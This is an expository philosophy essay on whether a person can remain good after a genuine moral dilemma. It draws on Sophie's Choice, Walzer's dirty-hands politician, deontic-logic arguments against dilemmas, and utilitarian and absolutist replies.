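# Whether a person can still be good after a moral dilemma with no clean option

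## The question: dilemmas, wrongdoing and what it means to call a person good

In the strict philosophical sense, a moral dilemma is a situation in which every option open to a person is morally wrong. The most widely discussed example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* (1979). Sophie is in a Nazi concentration camp with her two children. She chooses which child will live and which will die after a guard tells her that she must, and that both will die if she refuses.

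Few readers want to call Sophie a bad person. It is also hard to say that what she did was all right, since she picked out one of her own children for death. Add a common belief about good people, and her case yields an argument:

1. A good person does not do serious wrong.
2. In a genuine moral dilemma, whatever a person does is seriously wrong.
3. So anyone who has been through a genuine moral dilemma has done serious wrong.
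4. So nobody who has been through one is good.

If the first premise covers a whole life, the conclusion follows, and nobody is securely good, including people who have never faced a dilemma. Another mother, no better than Sophie, stays good because she never met that guard, but she might have met him. Philosophers use the term "circumstantial moral luck" for the way a person's moral record depends on situations she did not choose to face.

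The conclusion has two readings. On the first, Sophie's act shows that she was never good, which is hard to believe, because the guard would have made any mother he picked do something terrible. On the second, Sophie was good but her choice made her stop being good. The second reading is more serious, and most of the dispute is about whether anything like it could be true.

### The standard cases

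Three other cases come up almost as often as Sophie's. Jean-Paul Sartre, the French existentialist, described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation.

In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, King Agamemnon of Argos is leading a thousand ships against Troy on Zeus's orders when the goddess Artemis becalms them. A prophet tells him that only the sacrifice of his daughter Iphigenia will placate the goddess. Cowley's *Moral Dilemmas in Greek Tragedies* describes the alternative as slow starvation for everyone on the expedition, and Agamemnon has Iphigenia killed.

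Walzer (1973) invented the last case in *Political Action*. A politician wins office on a pledge to end a colonial war and goes to the colonial capital to negotiate. Rebels have planted bombs in apartment buildings there, timed to explode within a day, and his officials ask him to let them torture a captured rebel leader who very likely knows where the bombs are. He gives the order even though he believes torture is always wrong.

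Sophie can choose either child or refuse to choose, a third option that short retellings tend to leave out. If she refuses, both children die, so she has a strong moral reason to choose. But she has no moral reason to choose one child over the other. Agamemnon and the politician, by contrast, can each point to the many people his act is meant to save.

The cases also differ in how the person came to face the dilemma. People can easily get into one through their own fault, like the man in Nagel's *War and Massacre* who becomes engaged to two people and must now break his word to one of them. Nobody finds this disturbing as a fact about morality, because he had to do something wrong to get into the dilemma. The threat to goodness comes from dilemmas that the world, or somebody else's act, forces on a previously innocent person. Sophie's is plainly one of these. The politician's is less clear.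 Van Zyl, in *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?*, says he faces his dilemma through no fault of his own, whereas Walzer thinks that people who enter politics have "in an important sense chosen" to face such things. But running for office is not a wrong, so his case belongs with Sophie's.

Possible moral dilemmas also arise in more ordinary circumstances. Sayre-McCord's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) lists several, including disconnecting a parent from life support and ending a marriage. *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a woman who flees persecution with her children and leaves behind elderly parents who could not make the journey. She continues to feel that she violated an absolute duty. If such cases are genuine dilemmas, the argument implies that a great many people deserve condemnation.

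### What makes a dilemma genuine

In ordinary speech, "moral dilemma" covers far more than it does in philosophy. In *Moral Dilemmas*, a chapter on the psychology of such choices, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane find it natural to use the phrase whenever someone will get hurt whatever we do, or whenever we cannot meet all our obligations. Philosophers have not settled on a single definition of the narrower sense.

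Sayre-McCord gives the most direct definition. In a genuine moral dilemma, a person does something morally wrong whatever she does, and "wrong" means that blame or guilt would be appropriate. Sayre-McCord remarks that the less "wrong" implies, the less it matters whether there are dilemmas. This seems right, and it bears on the argument about goodness. If doing wrong meant only leaving someone with a complaint, good people would do wrong regularly, and the argument's first premise would have no appeal.

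The definition excludes several situations that resemble dilemmas. A decision may be so painful that no sane person could come through it undamaged, even though one of the options is permissible. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life may owe an apology without having acted wrongly. A person who can help only one of several equally needy strangers, none of whom has a particular claim on her, does not wrong the others.

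According to a second definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person in a dilemma ought to do each of two things and can do each, but cannot do both. Also, neither requirement is overridden. A requirement is overridden when it gives way to a stronger one, so that breaking it is not wrong. Plato gives the standard example of a conflict that is not a dilemma for this reason. You have borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind, and he asks for it back. You ought to return what you borrow and you ought to protect people from harm, but here protection clearly comes first.

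Authors disagree about that further condition. Nagel, Walzer and Gowans (1994) all allow for dilemmas in which one option is clearly less bad than the other. Nagel accepts that in extreme circumstances a person may have no choice but to do something terrible, and adds, "It does not become all right." Gowans argues that philosophers have spent too much effort on whether some conflicts are irresolvable, when the important question is whether wrongdoing is sometimes unavoidable. The central issue is whether it is still wrong to break a requirement that has been outweighed. The natural answer is no in the case of the borrowed weapon, but many people answer yes in the case of the tortured prisoner.

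On Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's view, a person can also be in a dilemma and do no wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong, who defends the existence of dilemmas, defines them by requirements of which neither overrides the other. As Cowley notes, he also holds that violating one of those requirements need not be wrong. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, uses another definition, on which a dilemma is genuine only if no course of action is morally correct all things considered. Lane then assumes that there are no such situations. Either the person ought to do A, or she ought to do B, or she has a disjunctive requirement, which she can meet by doing either. For Lane, the open question is whether someone can do the morally correct thing and still do wrong.

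So the same case can count as a dilemma for one author and not for another, even where they agree about everything else:

| A dilemma is genuine if | Sophie, choosing between her children | The politician |
|---|---|---|
| every option is wrong | Yes, unless she may permissibly save either | Yes, if torture stays wrong even as the lesser evil |
| neither requirement is overridden | Yes, since neither child's claim is stronger | No, if saving the residents comes first |
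| no option is morally correct all things considered | No, if she ought to save one or the other | No, if he ought to give the order |

A genuine moral dilemma is a situation in which every available option is morally wrong, even if one is less bad. This definition is the right one for the question about goodness because the argument depends only on the person's having done wrong. A dilemma is resolvable if there is a moral reason to prefer one option, though choosing it still involves a serious moral loss. It is irresolvable if there is no such reason, either because the options are equally bad or because they cannot be compared.

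Not knowing which option is right differs from having no right option. Sartre's student, who does not know whether he would make any difference to the war, shows how easily people confuse the two. Some philosophers say that if he did know, one obligation would be stronger: he should fight if he could help to defeat the Germans, and stay with his mother if he could not. If they are right, he has a permissible option but cannot tell which it is, so he may do wrong but does not have to. Others reply that his two obligations are equally weighty and that better information would not help him. Both sides accept that such ignorance is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that failing to see which obligation prevails does not show that neither does, which is a reason to be wary of arguing from examples. Sophie's case is harder to explain away like this because she knows exactly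 what the guard will do.

The two cases also involve different kinds of conflict. The student has two obligations and time for only one, while Sophie faces a conflict of prohibitions, in which everything she can do is something she ought not to do. Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles about obligation may rule out dilemmas like the student's but not dilemmas like Sophie's. A requirement to do one or the other also makes more sense for obligations. It is sensible advice for someone with two good causes and money for one, but less sensible for someone choosing between two forbidden acts. Lane does not think the difference matters, because the person should do whichever forbidden act is the lesser breach, or either one if they are equally bad. Lane may be right, but a conflict of prohibitions still makes it harder to call the person good, because she has to do something forbidden,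 whereas the student only leaves a duty undone.

### The decision, the act, the person and her life

"How should we regard him now?" Walzer asks about the politician. There are at least four things the question could be about.

One is his decision. Given the bombs and the time left, should he have decided to order the torture? Another is his act, what he did to the prisoner. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics (theories that explain right action in terms of good character), separates the two in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). As van Zyl explains the distinction, action guidance concerns what a person should decide, and action assessment concerns whether what she did was a good act, one that merits praise and that she could take pride in. Usually the right decision leads to a good act, but Hursthouse thinks that in some terrible situations it does not. Van Zyl accepts the distinction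 for the sake of argument but notes that it is controversial, since it is odd to judge the decision to do something differently from doing it.

Most writers on virtue think a person's character consists of lasting dispositions, such as honesty, compassion and good judgement. *Virtuous acts virtuous dispositions* (Hurka, 2014) describes this view as overwhelmingly dominant in contemporary virtue ethics. On the rival view, particular acts and feelings can be virtuous whether or not they come from a lasting trait. A single act under duress is weak evidence of someone's dispositions, but if virtue can lie in a single feeling, then what Sophie felt towards her children as she chose already counts towards her being good.

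Last comes how well his life goes. A person can have every virtue and a ruined life.

Luck affects these four in different ways, as van Zyl helps to show. Nobody finds it paradoxical that bad luck can wreck a life or that a bad upbringing can warp a character, because calling someone happy or virtuous does not imply that she controlled whether she became so. Calling her act wrong, however, does seem to imply control. So it is easy to explain how the guard could ruin Sophie's life, but much harder to explain how he could make her a wrongdoer.

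The numbered argument starts with what a person did and ends with a conclusion about what kind of person she is. The only premise connecting the two is that good people do no serious wrong.

### Flawless, virtuous or merely decent

How strong that premise is depends on what "good" means. In the most demanding sense, a good person has never done serious wrong. The premise is then true by definition, and if there are genuine dilemmas, the conclusion is true as well. But the conclusion then means only that Sophie has done serious wrong, which is also true of many people who have never faced a dilemma and whose friends rightly call them good.

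In a less demanding sense, a good person is a virtuous one, who has honesty, justice, kindness and practical wisdom as settled traits and acts from them. In this sense, the premise that good people do not do wrong is a substantive and plausible claim, since we learn that people are honest partly by noticing that they do not cheat. But it describes what virtuous people characteristically do, and the evidence for it comes from situations in which they could have avoided doing wrong.

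In the weakest sense, a good person is a decent one, who takes morality seriously, generally does right by others, and faces up to it when she has not. Decent people sometimes do wrong, so the premise would plainly be false without the word "serious". Whether it is false with that word is less obvious, since we forgive decent people for lies and neglect more readily than we would forgive them for torturing a prisoner.

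Curzer (2023) argues on general grounds that virtue ethics should do without ideals of character, which are "at best approximated, but never realized by real people". That is a good reason to set aside the flawless sense of "good", but the problem remains, because torturing a man and sending a child to her death fall below quite modest standards too. The argument against calling someone good after such an act has most force when applied to the virtuous and the decent, who are also the people we most want to go on calling good.

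### Four answers

The oldest answer is that at least one option is always permissible. Sayre-McCord counts Aquinas, Kant, Mill, Sidgwick, Ross and, on some interpretations, Aristotle among those who rule out genuine dilemmas. Aquinas made an exception only for people whose own earlier wrongdoing put them in the dilemma. Lane holds that wrongdoing is always avoidable, and van Zyl argues that a virtuous person can act well even in a tragic case. On all these views, Sophie had a permissible option. If she took it, she did nothing wrong, however terrible it was, and her choice gives no reason to question her goodness.

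Walzer accepts that the politician is guilty of wrongdoing but rejects the premise that good people never do wrong, so the politician may still be a good man. Gowans also holds that moral wrongdoing is sometimes inescapable, because our responsibilities to particular people can conflict, and it is wrong to violate them even then. Cowley takes Gowans's point to be that circumstances can force even a good person to do wrong.

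Hursthouse's answer depends on separating the right decision from the good act. In her sense, a tragic dilemma mars even a virtuous person's life, whatever she chooses. The virtuous person decides rightly and is blameless, so Hursthouse does not call her act wrong, but she does not call it good or right either, because it is too terrible. Hursthouse therefore rejects the second premise, as the traditional deniers do, but does not agree with them that the person has acted well.

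The remaining answer is that a dilemma can damage a person's goodness. Nagel's wording suggests this when he imagines an innocent person left with "no way to escape with his honor". The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for breaking them. When two of these conflict, the person caught between them inevitably fails morally. Showing that the person also becomes worse takes a further argument. Hursthouse herself offers some support for one when she grants that character is not immune to luck, since people brought up as racists may remain morally inferior through no fault of their own, whatever efforts they make. But her example involves years of upbringing, so it may not show that a choice made in moments, like Sophie's, can damage character in the same way.

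## The view that some option is always permissible, so goodness is never at stake

People who give the oldest answer, that some option is always permissible, reject the second premise of the argument against Sophie's goodness. They can agree that what she did was terrible and may have ruined her life, and deny only that it was wrong.

The best reason to accept this view is that someone accused of wrongdoing can ask, "What should I have done instead?" Usually the accuser has an answer. A liar, for example, should have told the truth or kept quiet. But someone who accuses Sophie would also condemn any alternative he could offer. If she had named the other child, he would accuse her of that, and if she had refused to choose, both children would have died. When a person has done as well as anyone could have in her place, it is hard to see what more her accuser wants from her.

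Many of the best-known moral philosophers ruled dilemmas out. Kant thought a conflict of duties inconceivable, because a duty is an action that is practically necessary and two opposite actions cannot both be necessary. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, concludes that for Kant only "grounds" of obligation can conflict, meaning considerations that do not yet settle what the person must do. Mill argued that morality must have a single ultimate standard, since two standards would sometimes approve and condemn the same conduct, and we would then need a further principle to decide between them. Sidgwick took it as a postulate of ethics that valid reasoning never leads to conflicting conclusions about what one ought to do. Ross allowed that "prima facie" duties, such as keeping a promise and helping someone, often conflict, but he did not count these as duties proper, which he thought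 never conflict.

Most of this states the view without arguing for it. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, defends the view but complains that its supporters had offered few or no arguments and that Ross's distinction presupposes the answer. Mill does give a reason by appealing to a single standard, but a single standard is not enough to prevent dilemmas. As Sayre-McCord points out, a theory whose only principle was "always keep your promises" would produce a dilemma whenever two promises conflicted.

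### Two derivations of a contradiction

The more rigorous arguments come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Take Sartre's student, and let A stand for joining the Free French and B for staying with his mother. "OA" means that he ought to do A, "CA" means that he can do A, "¬" means "not", "&" means "and", and "→" means "if … then". If he is in a genuine dilemma, three things are true:

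1. OA: he ought to join.
2. OB: he ought to stay.
3. ¬C(A & B): he cannot do both.

So far there is no contradiction. There would be none even if he ought to join and ought not to join (OA and O¬A), because the negation of "he ought to join" is "it is not the case that he ought to join" (¬OA). Sayre-McCord compares this with possibility, since it can be possible for me to leave the room and also possible for me not to.

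A contradiction appears once we add some plausible principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two ways of doing this. The first uses the principle of deontic consistency, OA → ¬O¬A, which rules out an action's being both obligatory and forbidden. It also uses the principle that whatever an obligatory act necessitates is itself obligatory: □(A → B) → (OA → OB). The box means "it is necessary that", in the sense that the physical facts leave no alternative. The derivation then runs:

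4. □(B → ¬A), from line 3: as things stand, if he stays, he does not join.
5. OB → O¬A, from line 4 and the second principle: if he ought to stay, he ought not to join.
6. O¬A, from lines 2 and 5: he ought not to join.
7. ¬O¬A, from line 1 and deontic consistency: it is not the case that he ought not to join.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both principles has to give up the dilemma.

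The second derivation also starts from lines 1 to 3. It uses "ought implies can" (OA → CA) and the agglomeration principle, (OA & OB) → O(A & B), under which a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.

8. O(A & B), from lines 1 and 2 and agglomeration: he ought to join and stay.
9. O(A & B) → C(A & B), from "ought implies can": if he ought to do both, he can do both.
10. ¬O(A & B), from lines 3 and 9: it is not the case that he ought to do both.

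Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other. As Fives (2024) notes in discussing the philosopher Bernard Williams, "ought implies can" does not produce this contradiction by itself. The student can join, and he can stay, but he cannot do both. Agglomeration is needed to conclude that he ought to do both.

### What believers in dilemmas give up

Williams rejected agglomeration. He said that someone who knows he is in a conflict thinks he ought to do each of two things, but does not think he ought to do both. The person can do each of them separately.

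This describes the student well, but if we reject agglomeration altogether, we lose inferences that we should keep. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows an example from John Horty. Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Plainly he ought to perform alternative service, but in standard deontic logic we can reach that conclusion only by first combining his two obligations into one. Beirlaen therefore proposes that we combine obligations only where the person can fulfil them all. This allows the inference about Smith but blocks line 8, because the student cannot fulfil all of his obligations. The restriction is sensible, since there is no point in combining duties that nobody could carry out together.

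E. J. Lemmon instead treated dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". To do more than restate his belief in dilemmas, he would need other kinds of cases in which people ought to do what they cannot. Chituc and colleagues (2016) may have found some. They gave people short stories about someone who could not do something, such as meet a friend at the agreed time, and asked whether he could do it, whether he ought to, and whether he was to blame. Answers about "ought" tracked answers about blame rather than answers about "can". In one story where the man was at fault for being unable to keep a promise, 60 per cent said that he still ought to keep it. Lane replies that this gives little support to dilemmas like Sophie's, because the participants tended to say such things only when the person was to blame for being unable to act, and Sophie is not to blame for the choice the guard forces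 on her.

Todd Bernard Weber also objects that "ought implies can" begs the question. He argues that the principle attracts us because we think it is up to us whether to be moral, and that this thought is another way of denying unavoidable wrongdoing. Lane replies that the two claims are different, because getting from one to the other takes a further premise. That seems correct, but the further premise is so obvious that nobody who believes in dilemmas will grant that it is up to us whether to be moral. Weber's objection is therefore fair as a point about who is likely to be persuaded.

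None of this affects the first derivation, which uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can". Few philosophers want to give up deontic consistency. Lemmon himself thought that a deontic logic without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Deontic consistency also follows from two simpler principles: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible if and only if it is not forbidden. Sayre-McCord reports that defenders of dilemmas usually resist the first. They say that the considerations that make an act a duty may show that it is permissible as far as those considerations go, while independent considerations make it forbidden.

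Other defenders reject the principle that whatever an obligatory act necessitates is also obligatory, for a reason that does not depend on dilemmas. Suppose I ought to help a man who has been robbed. Helping him necessitates his having been robbed, so by the principle he ought to have been robbed, which is absurd. Logicians call this the Good Samaritan paradox. The principle seems less odd in the student's case, where he ought to stay and staying rules out joining, so it is natural to infer that he ought not to join. Because of the paradox, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises opponents of dilemmas to rely on the first derivation, although most of the debate has been about the second.

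Sophie's case needs separate treatment because it is a conflict of prohibitions, which Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, finds harder to rule out than a conflict like the student's. In the student's case, if joining is obligatory, it is also permissible, which contradicts the claim that joining is forbidden. But one can say that all of Sophie's options are wrong without saying that any of them is obligatory. To derive a contradiction, her defender must add that if an act is forbidden, the person has an obligation to do one of the other available things instead. A believer in dilemmas will deny that Sophie has any such obligation.

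Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) replied to a different charge, that moral principles which lead to dilemmas must be inconsistent. She defined rules as consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them. Her example was a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The two rules give opposite results when a red ace meets a black two, but they are consistent because the cards could fall so that this never happens. In the same way, "keep your promises" and "help the injured" are consistent even though a person may be unable to do both.

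Marcus is right that a dilemma does not show a moral code to be inconsistent. However, McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, doubts that consistency was ever the main worry. He thinks people are bothered by a theory with dilemmas because it recommends incompatible actions and so fails to guide anyone. For example, a defence lawyer has a duty to keep a client's disclosures confidential and a duty of candour towards the court, which may include reporting the client's perjury. She could fulfil both in a world where clients never lied, but knowing this does not help her decide what to do about the client who has just lied.

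Marcus argued that because conflicts are real, we have a further duty to arrange our lives and institutions so that they seldom occur. A legal profession can rewrite its rules on perjury, and a person can be careful about what she promises. This is a good answer to the worry that believing in dilemmas makes people complacent, but it doesn't help Sophie, who had no say in how the camp was run. The two derivations also still stand, since they concern what a person ought to do in the situation she is actually in. To avoid contradiction, a believer in dilemmas must give up at least one principle used in each derivation.

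### Advice and doubt

In his 1978 paper, McConnell also argues from how people behave. Sartre's student asked for advice. If his adviser believed the dilemma was genuine, the adviser could only tell the student that he ought to do each of two incompatible things, which the student already knew. People who have made such choices also keep wondering whether they did right. Asking and wondering both seem reasonable, and McConnell thinks they make sense only if there is something the person really ought to do and he does not know what it is.

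McConnell considers the obvious reply that a person who is unsure whether his dilemma is genuine has reason to ask what he should do. McConnell responds by asking when the person should stop asking. If he never should, then people must always act as though there were a right answer, and they have no grounds for thinking that any particular case is a genuine dilemma. If he should stop at some point, then those who believe in dilemmas must dismiss as irrational a lot of doubt that seems sane.

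This argument has some force against people who think that no option in a genuine dilemma is better than another. It has much less force against anyone who thinks that all the options can be wrong and one of them still less bad. Walzer's politician could be certain that he will do wrong either way and still have good reason to ask which wrong is worse. The argument also doesn't fit Sophie's case very well, since no adviser could have told her which child to save.

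### The fairer counterpart

Sayre-McCord thinks that the logical arguments end in a stand-off, because each side can keep the principles it likes. His own argument against dilemmas is moral. It starts from the reaction that saying Sophie did wrong treats a victim as a wrongdoer, by holding her to demands that nobody could meet. He compares condemning her to a God condemning his creatures for breaking commandments after arranging the world so that they cannot keep them all. We would have a legitimate complaint against such a God, or against a legal system under which a citizen breaks the law whatever she does.

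We can turn this reaction into an argument. For any moral theory that allows dilemmas, we can construct a second theory that differs in only one clause. Where the first requires Sophie to save her son and also to save her daughter, the second requires her to save one or the other. In symbols, OA & OB becomes O(A ∨ B), where "∨" means "or". Sayre-McCord calls the second theory the first one's "fairer counterpart". It has the same values and the same sources of duty, but it does not demand the impossible. Most people who believe in dilemmas agree that demanding the impossible is unfair, which is partly why they call such situations tragic. So by their own standards the counterpart is better, unless something else favours the original. And if we should believe in dilemmas only if the best moral theory allows them, we should not believe in them.

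One objection to this view is that its defenders confuse a better theory of morality with a theory of a better morality. Suppose some friends work out what the law is and then discuss what it should be. They may agree on a fairer set of laws, but this wouldn't show that they were wrong about the existing ones. Similarly, a morality without dilemmas might be fairer than the one we have. That would give us a reason to wish there were no dilemmas, but no reason to think there are none.

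Sayre-McCord answers that morality is unlike law in this respect. If the friends had spent the day working out the principles of morality and then found a morally better set that evening, they would have reason to revise the day's results. To ask what the principles of morality are is partly to ask which deserve our allegiance.

This answer is only partly convincing. Imagine two sisters, one living near their ailing father and the other abroad. The first will have to do far more for him, which is unfair to her, though nobody has treated her unfairly. Moral rules under which she was excused would in one way be fairer, but that is no evidence that she has no duty to look after him. Sayre-McCord could reply that excusing her would leave the father without care, whereas his extra clause takes nothing from anyone, since Sophie can save only one child under either theory. This is a good reply,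 but the whole argument then depends on that claim about the clause, and Gowans would deny it. If Sophie has a separate responsibility to each of her children, then under a theory that merges these into a duty to save one of them, the child she doesn't save has no unmet claim.

Sayre-McCord concedes that his argument does not work against a theory whose basic principles entail incompatible obligations, and that there may be more such theories than he thinks. He is also torn over whether principles themselves can be unfair, or only the people who apply them. If only people can be unfair, he would argue instead that principles which allow dilemmas would have us blame people unfairly. This version is more persuasive because it concerns how we should treat Sophie. But it works only against people who think that wrongdoers deserve blame, and according to Lane, both Gowans and Tessman suggest that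 a person can do wrong without being blameworthy. They could agree that Sophie is a victim, but they would then need to explain why blameless wrongdoing should count against anyone's goodness.

### Lane on right acts that leave distress

Lane's thesis makes little use of deontic logic, on the ground that it does not explain why people in these situations are so distressed or why their distress seems appropriate. Lane starts from two intuitions that seem to conflict: that an action which is right all things considered cannot also be wrong, and that a person who has made the right choice in a moral conflict may still appropriately feel bad about what she did. Besides Sophie, Lane's examples include the fictional President Bartlet in *The West Wing*, who has a foreign official assassinated for supporting terrorism. The programme encourages viewers to think he was justified, yet the last scene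 leaves him in shadow. Lane notes that if he did wrong as well as right, he plausibly ought to face legal consequences for the wrong.

Lane trusts the first intuition for two reasons. First, it is purely formal, because it limits what moral theories can look like without praising or condemning anything in particular. Self-interest, strong emotion, upbringing and evolution can all distort moral intuitions, but it is hard to see how any of them could have produced this one. Second, it fits the control principle, which holds that how morally a person acts cannot depend on things outside her control. If a person could do wrong even by choosing rightly, the wrong would not be under her control.

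Lane accounts for the distress using what Susan Wolf calls "the nameless virtue", a readiness to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, including those for which one is not at fault. The person feels "agent-regret", Williams's term for the special regret of having caused a harm oneself. She may owe something to the people she harmed, and Lane thinks that she and they should work out together what she owes. But she has not wronged anyone by choosing as she did.

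This gives people who deny dilemmas a far more humane account than "you did the right thing, so stop worrying", but it is less secure as a proof that unavoidable wrongdoing is impossible. One can agree that a right act is never wrong and still deny that Bartlet's act was right, since perhaps it was only the least wrong thing he could do. Lane relies on arguments by Gowans and Daniel Statman for the assumption that some course of action is always morally correct, and the formal intuition does not support it. The control principle gives it more support, since a person with only wrong options has no control over whether she does wrong. But people who believe in dilemmas already reject that principle, because they think luck can make someone a wrongdoer. Lane's own account also allows for some luck, because the person acquires obligations through no fault of her own. Lane argues that this luck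 is harmless because it affects what she owes, not whether she did wrong.

### The lesser evil or refusal

People who agree that some option is always permissible can disagree about which one it is. Many look for the lesser evil. According to McConnell, if one option is the least evil, the person really ought to choose it. She can regret having had only bad options, but not having chosen the best of them. Rajczi, in *When Can One Requirement Override Another?*, states the usual rule behind this view, which is that the stronger of two conflicting requirements is binding, and if they are equally strong, the person must fulfil one or the other. Rajczi thinks the rule gives the correct result in some conflicts but not all. Under this rule, the politician should order the torture if that really is the only way to save the residents, and Sophie should save one of her children, assuming she may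 pick either.

Absolutists reject this way of reasoning. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), defended the traditional view that certain acts, such as killing the innocent, are forbidden whatever the consequences. An absolutist about torture will say that the politician must refuse, and that the bombers are responsible for the deaths that follow. Rules that never give way need not produce dilemmas, because a person can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by not acting. Alan Donagan, in *The Theory of Morality* (1977), added that our duty to help others extends only to what we can do for them by permissible means. If so, the politician has no duty to save the residents by torture, and nothing conflicts with his duty not to torture.

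There might still be situations in which every course, including doing nothing, is forbidden. Peter Geach, in *God and the Soul* (1969), relied on God to prevent them. He argued that a rational God does not command the impossible and can ensure, by his providence, that nobody innocently faces such a choice. Someone who does not share Geach's faith needs Donagan's approach, which is to state the prohibitions so carefully that they never conflict unless a person's own earlier wrongdoing has created the conflict.

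In Sophie's case, the absolutist's verdict depends heavily on how her act is described. She can avoid taking any part in the killing by refusing to choose. If naming a child amounts to helping the guard kill that child, an absolutist must say that she should have refused and let both die. But he could also say that she was rescuing one of two children the guard was going to kill anyway, and that the murder was entirely the guard's. In that case she did nothing forbidden. The second description is more plausible and kinder. Still, it is uncomfortable that a fine point about what she intended should decide whether she did nothing wrong or helped to murder her child.

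The two approaches also disagree about which choice is a serious and avoidable wrong. If the politician should choose the lesser evil, then he does wrong by refusing to order the torture, even if he refuses out of scruple, because he lets the residents die when he ought to save them. If the absolutist is right, he does wrong by giving the order, and he cannot plead that he had no innocent option, because he could have refused.

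Anscombe wrote that someone who thinks in advance that it is an open question whether to have an innocent man executed "shows a corrupt mind". But she added in a footnote that a person who thinks so in the actual situation is only a normally tempted human being. If we extend this to torture, a politician who authorizes it when bombs are about to go off has done something terrible, but not something that only a corrupt person would do. An official who had calmly planned in advance to use torture would look worse.

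So denying that there are dilemmas protects the goodness only of people who choose correctly, not of the politician who thinks hard, acts in good faith and picks the wrong option. McConnell accepts that people in these situations often have to act before they know what they ought to do. An honest mistake under that pressure is a better excuse than most, but the wrong it excuses was still avoidable.

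## The view that a good person can do wrong and show goodness by owning it

Walzer thinks that the politician who orders torture did wrong even if he chose correctly, and that he may still be a good man. He calls this having "dirty hands," which means doing wrong by doing what was best on the whole. The phrase comes from a play by Sartre in which Hoederer, a Communist leader, tells a young comrade that he has plunged his hands in filth and blood, and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer answers that he does not think he could govern innocently himself.

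### The candidate and the politician

Walzer starts from the common belief that politicians are morally worse than the rest of us. He suggests that we single them out because they claim to act for us while also serving themselves, rule over us, and use or threaten violence. Decent people still enter politics to do some good, but they can do none unless they win, and they have to compete with people who lie and cheat. If it is sometimes right to try to win, it must sometimes be right to get one's hands dirty, which requires doing wrong.

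In Walzer's milder case, a candidate who ought to win an election can do so only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who wants contracts for school construction over the next four years. The candidate is reluctant even to consider it. He may have reasons beyond feeling unclean around the ward boss, and Walzer says his reluctance would be of little interest without them. He may believe that people support him because they expect him to refuse such deals, suspect that his own career tempts him more than the cause does, or simply think the deal dishonest. These scruples show that he is a good man, but we still hope he will overcome them, and we want the deal to be made by him rather than by someone without scruples. In Walzer's paradoxical phrase, we know he is doing right "because he knows he is doing wrong".

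The other case is the politician who orders torture to find the hidden bombs. He had often condemned torture during his campaign, and his supporters took this as a sign of his goodness. Walzer thinks he should now feel guilt, which includes the belief that one did wrong, and not only regret, however strong. St Augustine described a soldier who was melancholy about killing in a just war, but Augustine did not believe that the soldier did wrong. The politician believes that he himself did, and Walzer agrees. His willingness to acknowledge and bear this guilt is "the only evidence he can offer us" that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it. He would have refused to give the order if he were only a moral man, and he would pretend that his hands were clean if he were only a politician.

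On Walzer's account, the politician's guilt shows that he still holds the principle he broke, but it does not make him good. That seems right, but guilt is not the only evidence of his goodness. We could also ask whether he tried everything else first, whether he told the public what he had done, and how he treated the prisoner afterwards.

### Three utilitarian replies

Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare. If torture had the best consequences, they will say that a politician who ordered it did right and has nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer considers three ways of developing this view.

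The simplest view Walzer considers is that people should judge each case afresh, by the options, the likely results and what they can know at the time. Someone who does this in good faith may make a serious mistake, but he cannot commit a moral crime. If he had learned from childhood to decide this way, he would have no inhibitions to overcome. Walzer finds this an improbable picture of moral life, because we share rules with other people and have to explain ourselves to them when we break one.

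A utilitarian can make room for rules by treating them as guidelines that summarise past calculations. They save time in ordinary cases and warn us to be careful in exceptional ones. On this view, a person who worries conscientiously and then breaks a guideline for good reasons may be proud of himself. Walzer objects that people who break moral rules offer excuses as well as justifications. According to the philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Walzer follows here, people typically admit a fault when they make an excuse and deny one when they offer a justification. Hamlet does both when he tells his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." He points to the kindness he expects to result, but he does not deny that he is being cruel.

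People might talk this way only because they were brought up to give rules more authority than the rules have. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thinks such an upbringing is good because most people calculate badly under pressure and do better if they treat rules as more than guidelines. A person who feels guilty about breaking a rule will wait until disaster is close and almost certain before breaking it. Without that guilt, Hare says, the person "would not be such a good man".

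Walzer objects that if a politician comes to believe that this kind of guilt is useful but that he has done nothing wrong, he will tend to stop feeling it, and its benefit will be lost. Walzer allows that some people may go on feeling a kind of superstitious anxiety, but the more fully they accept the theory, the less guilt they are likely to feel. This is a real problem for Hare, who would have to hope that politicians do not fully accept his theory. It does not show that the theory is false, since a belief can be both true and harmful to spread.

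It is also unpleasant to encourage guilt in people we think innocent, because guilt hurts. Walzer illustrates this with the practice of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges without telling anyone who has them. Even if the execution is not wrong, the men may feel guilty because the inhibition against killing is so strong, and not knowing who fired a real bullet makes the guilt easier to bear. Walzer is glad whenever the trick works, since it spares an innocent man some suffering.

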